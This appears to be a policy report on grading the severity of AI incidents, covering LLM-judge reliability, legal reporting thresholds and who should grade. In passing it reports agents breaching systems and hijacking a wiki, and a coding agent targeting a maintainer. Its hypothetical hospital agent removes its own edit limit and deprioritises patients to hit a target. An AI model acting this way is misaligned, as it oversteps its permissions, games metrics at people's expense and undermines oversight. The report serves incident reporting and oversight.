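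Models may also underuse the ends of a scale, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative lists clustered scores among the risks for its tracker. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, tested this with 597 clock drawings, which doctors score from 0 to 5 to screen for cognitive impairment. GPT-5 was within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, but it gave the top score to only 22% of those that deserved it and scored 57 of the 97 worst drawings as 1 instead of 0. Giving it thirty graded examples raised its accuracy from 22% to 52% on the best drawings, but only from 35% to 41% on the worst. The effect may be weaker at the top of a severity scale, because a death is easier to recognise than a badly drawn clock. Checking accuracy separately for each grade would test this.

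The wording and numbering of the scale can change the grades too. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, identify biases from the order of the grades in the instructions and from their labels. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, finds that scores depend on the range of numbers offered. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate how toxic sentences were. Changing only the numbers on the scale moved a model's average by up to 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Most of this effect came from a scale that ran from −3 to 3, perhaps because models treat zero as "neutral". *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) suggests reversing the scale, so that 1 is the worst grade, and checking whether the grades change more than they do when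 the model repeats the task.

Using several models helps less than it seems to, because they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes they are worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although nine independent models of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds a similar result for ten open-weight models, worth about 3.5 votes.

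Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging three models' ratings reduced the deviation from human ratings by 35% or more. This and the earlier result can both be right, because averaging helps if one model is too harsh and another too lenient, but not if they all misread the same case. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three models judged chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis. Their majority vote had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, compared with 0.75 for the best single model. The vote may still be the safer choice for a team that doesn't yet know which model is best.

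Agreement between models can also hide a real dispute between people. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) looked at Thai bar exam answers, including three on which one examiner marked very differently from two others. Models of nearly every size and maker gave marks close to those of the two. If models replaced the examiners, the data would no longer show that the examiners disagree.

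After revising a model's instructions, the team should test them on cases that nobody used for the revision, as the MIT team now plans to do. The team could use 150 of its 250 cases to improve the instructions and set aside the other 100 for testing. If it revises the instructions again after seeing the results, it needs new test cases. These cases should be recent, because a model may have read about older incidents in training and know how they ended, even if the evidence file stops before that point.

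### How much agreement is enough

These minimums for kappa are a judgement, and other people could reasonably choose different ones:

| Use | Minimum kappa | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Counting trends | About 0.4 | The same grading method throughout, checked every year on a fixed set of cases |
| Comparing companies | About 0.6 | The same raters grade every company's cases |
| Triggering a legal duty | About 0.8 at the boundary that matters | Two independent grades for cases near the boundary, and a third if they differ |

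*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) shows why trends need the least agreement between raters. It compared people's and models' ratings of chatbot behaviour. The correlations were between 0.14 and 0.60 for single answers, but they improved substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings for each chatbot. Consistently harsh grading also does little damage to a trend, but a change in how harshly raters grade distorts it, so the fixed set matters more here than a high kappa.

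Comparisons between companies are more vulnerable to rater error. Suppose 20% of one company's incidents are truly severe and 10% of another's, and raters mark 10% of severe incidents as not severe and 10% of the rest as severe. The measured shares will be 26% and 18%, so the first company's rate will look about 1.4 times the second's when it is actually twice as high. If each company grades its own incidents, differences between raters can also look like differences in safety.

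Legal triggers need the most agreement because a single error has consequences. With two evenly used grades, a kappa of 0.8 still means that raters disagree on one case in ten. A company wouldn't want its legal duties to depend on which rater it got, even though many people would call 0.8 excellent and it counts as "strong" under the stricter of the two sets of labels in *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*. Measuring a kappa of 0.8 to within 0.10 would take about 140 cases, half on each side of the boundary.

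Language models should not make these decisions alone yet. Sunkavalli tested one of the harsher models at a pass mark of 600 points. Before correction, the model failed essays that humans had passed in 56% of all cases. After adjustment with 100 human-scored essays, it still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of the mark.

### When raters agree on the wrong thing

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that two models choosing the better of two answers repeated their verdicts almost perfectly (above 0.95) but clearly favoured answers in one position. A severity scale can also produce consistent ratings that are wrong. If it were based on the number of news articles about an incident, raters would agree, but they would be measuring press coverage instead of severity.

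The repairs make raters more likely to agree on a wrong grade, because each replaces some judgement with something easier to check. The team therefore needs to test validity separately. It could show people pairs of cases and ask which was worse, describing what the victims went through but leaving out the grades and any help the victims received. Some of the people asked should have experienced similar harm. If people often choose the case with the lower grade, the scale is in the wrong order, and further training would only make raters agree on the wrong answer more often.

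## Connect the grades to reporting duties and get them adopted

Raters in an agreement study gain nothing by choosing one grade over another. But if a severe grade obliges a company to report the incident to a regulator, the company has a reason to grade low, and victims' lawyers have a reason to grade high. US employers similarly had a reason to keep injuries off their logs.

A company can under-grade incidents without lying, because honest raters disagree, and a less reliable scale gives it more room to do so. Suppose two raters sort 100 incidents into reportable and not reportable, and each calls half of them reportable. If their kappa is 0.8, they disagree on 10 incidents, and a company that reports only those both raters call reportable files 45 reports instead of 50. If their kappa is 0.4, they disagree on 30, and the company files only 35.

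Companies can also delay reporting. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

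But companies sometimes report more than they have to. OpenAI told the European Commission that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, although the event probably fell below the legal threshold for reporting (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). It filed no formal report on another security incident, RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Outsiders can't tell whether the company judged the two events differently or had other reasons.

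### Legal thresholds in late 2026

The EU AI Act creates two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report them to national authorities. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report them to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for the general-purpose model developers.

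California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition of a reportable event as SB 53. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of the RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

| Scheme | What has to happen | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
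|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Start date unclear |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The same | "Without undue delay" | In force |
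| EU code of practice | The same, with its own deadline for serious cyber breaches | 5 days for a serious cyber breach, 15 for serious harm | Voluntary; OpenAI has signed |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and so materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
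| New York, RAISE Act; Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | Start at the beginning of 2027 |
| OECD | Three tiers: incident, serious incident and disaster | None | Definitions only, with no duty to report |

It is unclear when the obligations for high-risk systems start because the EU has changed its timetable. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the main obligations for eight categories of high-risk system moved to 2 December 2027. In September 2026, a website that publishes the Act still listed 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU's changes mostly gave it more time.

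The European definition depends heavily on the word "serious", but the Act doesn't say how bad a harm must be to qualify. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes broad criticism from industry that many of the terms are undefined or vague. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on draft guidance meant to clarify them, but no final version seems to have followed.

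California defines catastrophic risk much more precisely, requiring more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Gomez and colleagues point out that this excludes, for example, a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users.

Lawyers disagree even about the best-known recent case, in which OpenAI's models broke into the Hugging Face platform. Fischer and Presta think the European definition arguably doesn't cover it, since nobody was hurt and no infrastructure failed. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, concludes that OpenAI had to report the break-in, but that similar future incidents may escape the duty. OpenAI reported it, but the AI Office found the report insufficient and opened an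 investigation that also covers Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

The dispute over the wiki is similar. The code's deadlines apply to serious cyber breaches and serious harm, and the takeover was neither (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). Reports under the code also go to the authorities, not the public, so they would not by themselves fill the gaps in public databases.

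### One event under each scheme

Suppose a vendor sells hospitals an AI agent that runs on a frontier developer's model and sorts emergency patients by urgency. One night the agent removes a limit on which records it may edit, and moves complicated cases down the queue to meet a target for waiting times. The table covers two possible outcomes, assuming that the same thing happens in each jurisdiction and that the EU classes the agent as high-risk.

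| Scheme | A nurse notices in time | A patient waits too long and loses a leg |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No duty | The vendor reports within 15 days, once the duty applies |
| EU AI Act and code, general-purpose models | No duty to report | The developer reports without undue delay, and within 15 days if it signed the code, provided that its model led to the harm |
| California | No duty | The developer reports within 15 days if this was a "loss of control" |
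| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | No duty | The developer reports within 72 hours on the same condition |
| OECD | Hazard (near miss) | Serious incident, but no duty |
| Illustrative ladder | P6 at worst | 5 |

If the patient died, the vendor's EU reporting deadline would fall to 10 days. If other hospitals were still running the agent, California's 24-hour deadline might apply. California's deception clause doesn't apply to the first ending, because it covers models that deceive their own developer, whereas this agent got around the vendor's limit.

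The fault is identical in both columns, and whether anybody has to report it depends only on the nurse's attention. The code of practice helps a little. Hennis notes that under the code, signatories should take near misses into account when they identify risks and review their safety frameworks, although the Act itself contains no mention of near misses.

A severity grade can't replace the legal tests, because those tests also depend on who made the system and whether anyone lost control of it. The grades also don't correspond exactly to the word "serious". Harms at grades 5 and 6 would almost certainly qualify as serious harm to health. Grade 4 includes both danger to life, which probably qualifies, and the loss of a year's income, which may not. An unlawfully biased hiring tool could infringe fundamental rights even if the rejected applicant soon found a better job, so even a grade 1 harm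 could be reportable. A published table linking grades to legal terms would help companies, but regulators would have to write one for each law.

### A framework for international escalation

Gomez and colleagues built a set of rules for deciding when an incident needs an international response, and compared it with the law as it stood in April 2026. Assessors go through eight criteria in order:

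1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
3. Did the incident involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights or loss of developer control? If so, escalate at once, even if nobody has come to harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it "severe" or "catastrophic" on the MIT scale?
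6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Did a near miss reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries?

The outcome is "escalate" (countries need to coordinate), "alert" (they should share information or offer help) or "discard" (no international response). The researchers tried the framework on ten incidents and varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change.

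| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Cyber-espionage by a Chinese-linked group using Claude Code; sexual deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; Russian disinformation planted in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
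| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in which nobody confirmed that AI played a part; AI targeting by the Israeli military; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The framework worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as the espionage. Its result for the ricin plot depends heavily on the first criterion, and would change from discard to escalate if investigators later found that a chatbot had helped with the poison.

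The results for manipulation and psychological harm are less convincing than they look in the table. Apart from the immediate triggers in the third criterion, an incident needs a severity of at least 4 to escalate. The deepfakes and the harm to chatbot users both escalated, although neither had reached 4 in any category. The assessors seem to have raised the grade because so many people were affected, but the scale has no rule for doing that. Escalating may well have been right, but another team could follow the same rules and decide differently.

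California requires a report on loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. The framework removes that condition, but the coding agent, its one test case for loss of control, still got only an alert. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or its underlying model, so assessors could hardly establish whether a developer had lost control. The hospital agent would raise the same difficulty. Assessors who called it a loss of developer control would escalate at once, while others would probably issue an alert at most.

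Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently. They did not measure agreement between independent raters, and two of their ten incidents share an entry in the AIID. The test is useful for finding gaps in the rules, but it provides little evidence of how reliably people would apply them.

A reporting duty can cover widespread harm by having two triggers, the grade and the number of people affected. EU financial firms already have several thresholds for technology failures, including more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours' disruption and more than €100,000 in losses. They must also combine incidents that share a root cause. An AI rule could require a report for any harm at grade 4 or above, or when a grade 2 harm affects 10,000 people. This would capture many smaller harms without grading any of them as severe.

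Some harms have no clear start or end, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring these continuously and reporting unusual changes. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or about 500,000 people, had risk factors. A regulator could require a report if that share rose to 0.10%, an increase of more than 200,000 people. But this rule would treat the first 500,000 as normal. A company whose rate was high but steady would have to report less than one whose rate started low and rose slightly, so the regulator would also need a fixed upper limit.

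### Who should assign the grade

At present, companies mostly grade their own incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an internal response plan in which staff decide whether an event is a safety incident, how severe it is and whether the law requires a report. Internal grading is fast, and the staff have the logs. But Gomez and colleagues observe that developers, who usually see a hazard first, have the least incentive to report it. They may also be unable to tell whether it hurt anyone outside their systems.

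OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary process in September 2026 for disclosing misalignment, meaning cases in which its models behave in unintended or concerning ways, along with six reports. Any employee can flag a case. Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI publishes within six business days if a case is ready and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation, while complex cases take longer. These deadlines depend on how much work remains, so they don't show how severe a case was. Employees who disagree with a decision to withhold a case can appeal to senior leadership, but not to anyone outside the company.

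A regulator has less reason than the company to grade an incident low, and it can demand evidence, but it may still depend on the company for the facts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had experienced and where these had affected the EU. An open letter that Uuk describes urges the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies declare about themselves.

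An independent panel could learn to grade more consistently, much like the central reviewers in the Finnish study. It would need funding that didn't come from the companies it graded and a legal right to the records. It would also be too slow to meet a 72-hour deadline.

These roles can be combined. The company would report based on simple facts, such as a hospital admission or unauthorised access to someone else's system, and add a provisional grade. The panel would then regrade every case near a legal boundary and a random sample of the rest, including cases the company had decided not to report. If the panel left out unreported cases, a company could avoid review by giving its worst cases very low grades. The panel should publish how often it changed each company's grades and in which direction. Honest mistakes should include grades that are too high as well as too low, so a company whose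 grades the panel nearly always raises is probably under-grading.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reviewed nine safety-critical US industries and found that reporting systems seldom serve both learning and accountability, because people are reluctant to report to an agency that might fine them. It suggests a separate system for each purpose. A confidential channel could collect near misses and grades for learning, while a mandatory one handled serious harm. The Commission's template for general-purpose models tries to reduce the fear of reporting by making clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. However, that wording can't protect a company from the consequences of what it reports.

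Graders need records of what the system did and what happened to people. Sidhu and colleagues list user interactions, the agent's actions, changes to its permissions, the safeguards in place and who approved what. The record should give separate dates for when harm began, ended and was discovered, and mark each as known, estimated or unknown. Graders should be careful with "end date", which can mean the day engineers fixed the system or the day people stopped suffering.

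Hospitals and victims should be able to send the panel evidence directly, because the company's own records are not enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. They also point out that the Commission's template mainly covers harm to users, while the OECD's framework covers other groups. The person harmed may not be a user, such as a pedestrian hit by an automated car or a woman shown in somebody else's deepfake. However, logs contain private conversations, and removing names doesn't always keep users anonymous, so only the people who grade the case should have access.

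### Institutions that could spread a scale

The surgical scale spread through research, and more than 1,300 randomised trials had chosen it or its index by 2023. AI has no single profession with journals and societies that could play this part, but several institutions could do some of it:

| In surgery | Possible counterpart for AI | What it could require |
|---|---|---|
| Journals | Journals and conferences that publish incident research | The full range of grades, the version of the scale and a measure of agreement |
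| Clinical trials | Pilots of AI in hospitals, banks and public agencies | Graded harms as an outcome chosen in advance |
| Surgical societies | Standards bodies and professional associations | Training, worked examples and rulings on hard cases |
| Hospital records | Incident databases and regulators' templates | A severity field with the evidence for each grade |

Incident databases are probably the best place to start, because they already hold thousands of cases and a grade in the AIID doesn't lead to a fine. But *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that most of the AIID's top contributors come from civil society, and that industry and government also have to take part for a database to improve safety. It gives the example of a US directory of dam incidents, which draws on federal programmes, dam engineers, professional organisations and private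 collections.

A regulator's template could spread a scale much faster, because companies would have to fill it in. But if the scale later proved unreliable, its errors would already affect legal duties. A regulator could reduce this risk by making the severity field optional for a year and having two people grade a sample of the reports. Companies may be willing to help. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI wants to develop more objective disclosure criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

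### One scale or one for each sector

The case for one scale is strongest for general-purpose models. The same model can draft medical notes, screen job applicants and run a shop's help desk, and separate scales would make it hard to see where it did the most harm. A developer would also have to grade the same fault several times for different authorities.

Sector-specific scales fit local work better than general ones. A nurse can grade a medication error more easily with examples about doses than with general phrases about outside help, and the evidence from medication errors supports specific guidance. Hospitals and banks already have their own reporting rules and are unlikely to abandon them for AI.

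Common grades with separate examples for each sector seem the best compromise. They would keep grades comparable, like the Japanese surgeons' detailed criteria and unlike the heart surgeons' modified rules. For AI incidents in hospitals, a panel of experts could rule that an extra blood test counts as grade 2, but could not decide whether a death counts as grade 5. Somebody would have to check each sector's examples against the others, or the same grade would slowly come to mean different things in different sectors.

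The forms and reporting channels can still differ. In the US, the MedWatch system for medicines offers different formats to different reporters, while the Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for groups such as pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers. More incidents also get reported when there are more channels. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife in which one group of aviation staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that others had already filed.

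### Keep trends comparable when the scale changes

Any scale will need revision, and new wording can shift the grades even when the incidents themselves haven't changed. Suppose 20% of last year's incidents were grade 4 or above, and 26% are this year under new wording. To see how much of the rise comes from the wording, the scale's maintainers could regrade 200 of last year's cases with it. If 25% of those now reach grade 4 or above, the wording explains about five of the six extra percentage points. That estimate has a margin of error of about three points, so the remaining point could easily be chance.

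This works only if the old records are good enough to grade again. Databases should store the facts behind each grade, such as the number of people injured, the days in custody and the help they needed. They should also store the version number of the scale used for each grade.

Maintainers should distinguish clarifications from changes to a boundary. They can publish a new example that settles a disputed case at any time, as long as they date it. They should move a boundary rarely, perhaps once every five years, and always publish regraded cases with the change. They should also review thresholds set as fixed sums of money, such as $1 billion, because inflation slowly lowers them in real terms.

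Sidhu and colleagues ask how categories can stay meaningful as technology changes. They give the example of a scheme that sorted incidents by technical method before transformers, the design behind today's language models, existed. It would now put most incidents under "other". Severity grades should age better if they describe what happened to people, since a broken leg is the same injury whatever software caused it. New kinds of harm will still appear, and maintainers can add examples of them without renumbering the grades.

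Changes in the law can distort trends too. The number of official reports may well rise in 2027 when the New York and Illinois duties begin, even if AI causes no more harm than before. Analysts could limit comparisons to incidents reportable under both the old and new rules.

If a law refers to a severity scale, it should name a particular version. Otherwise the scale's maintainers could change a company's legal duties by editing a definition. But the law will then sometimes lag behind the scale, and companies may temporarily have to record two grades for the same incident.
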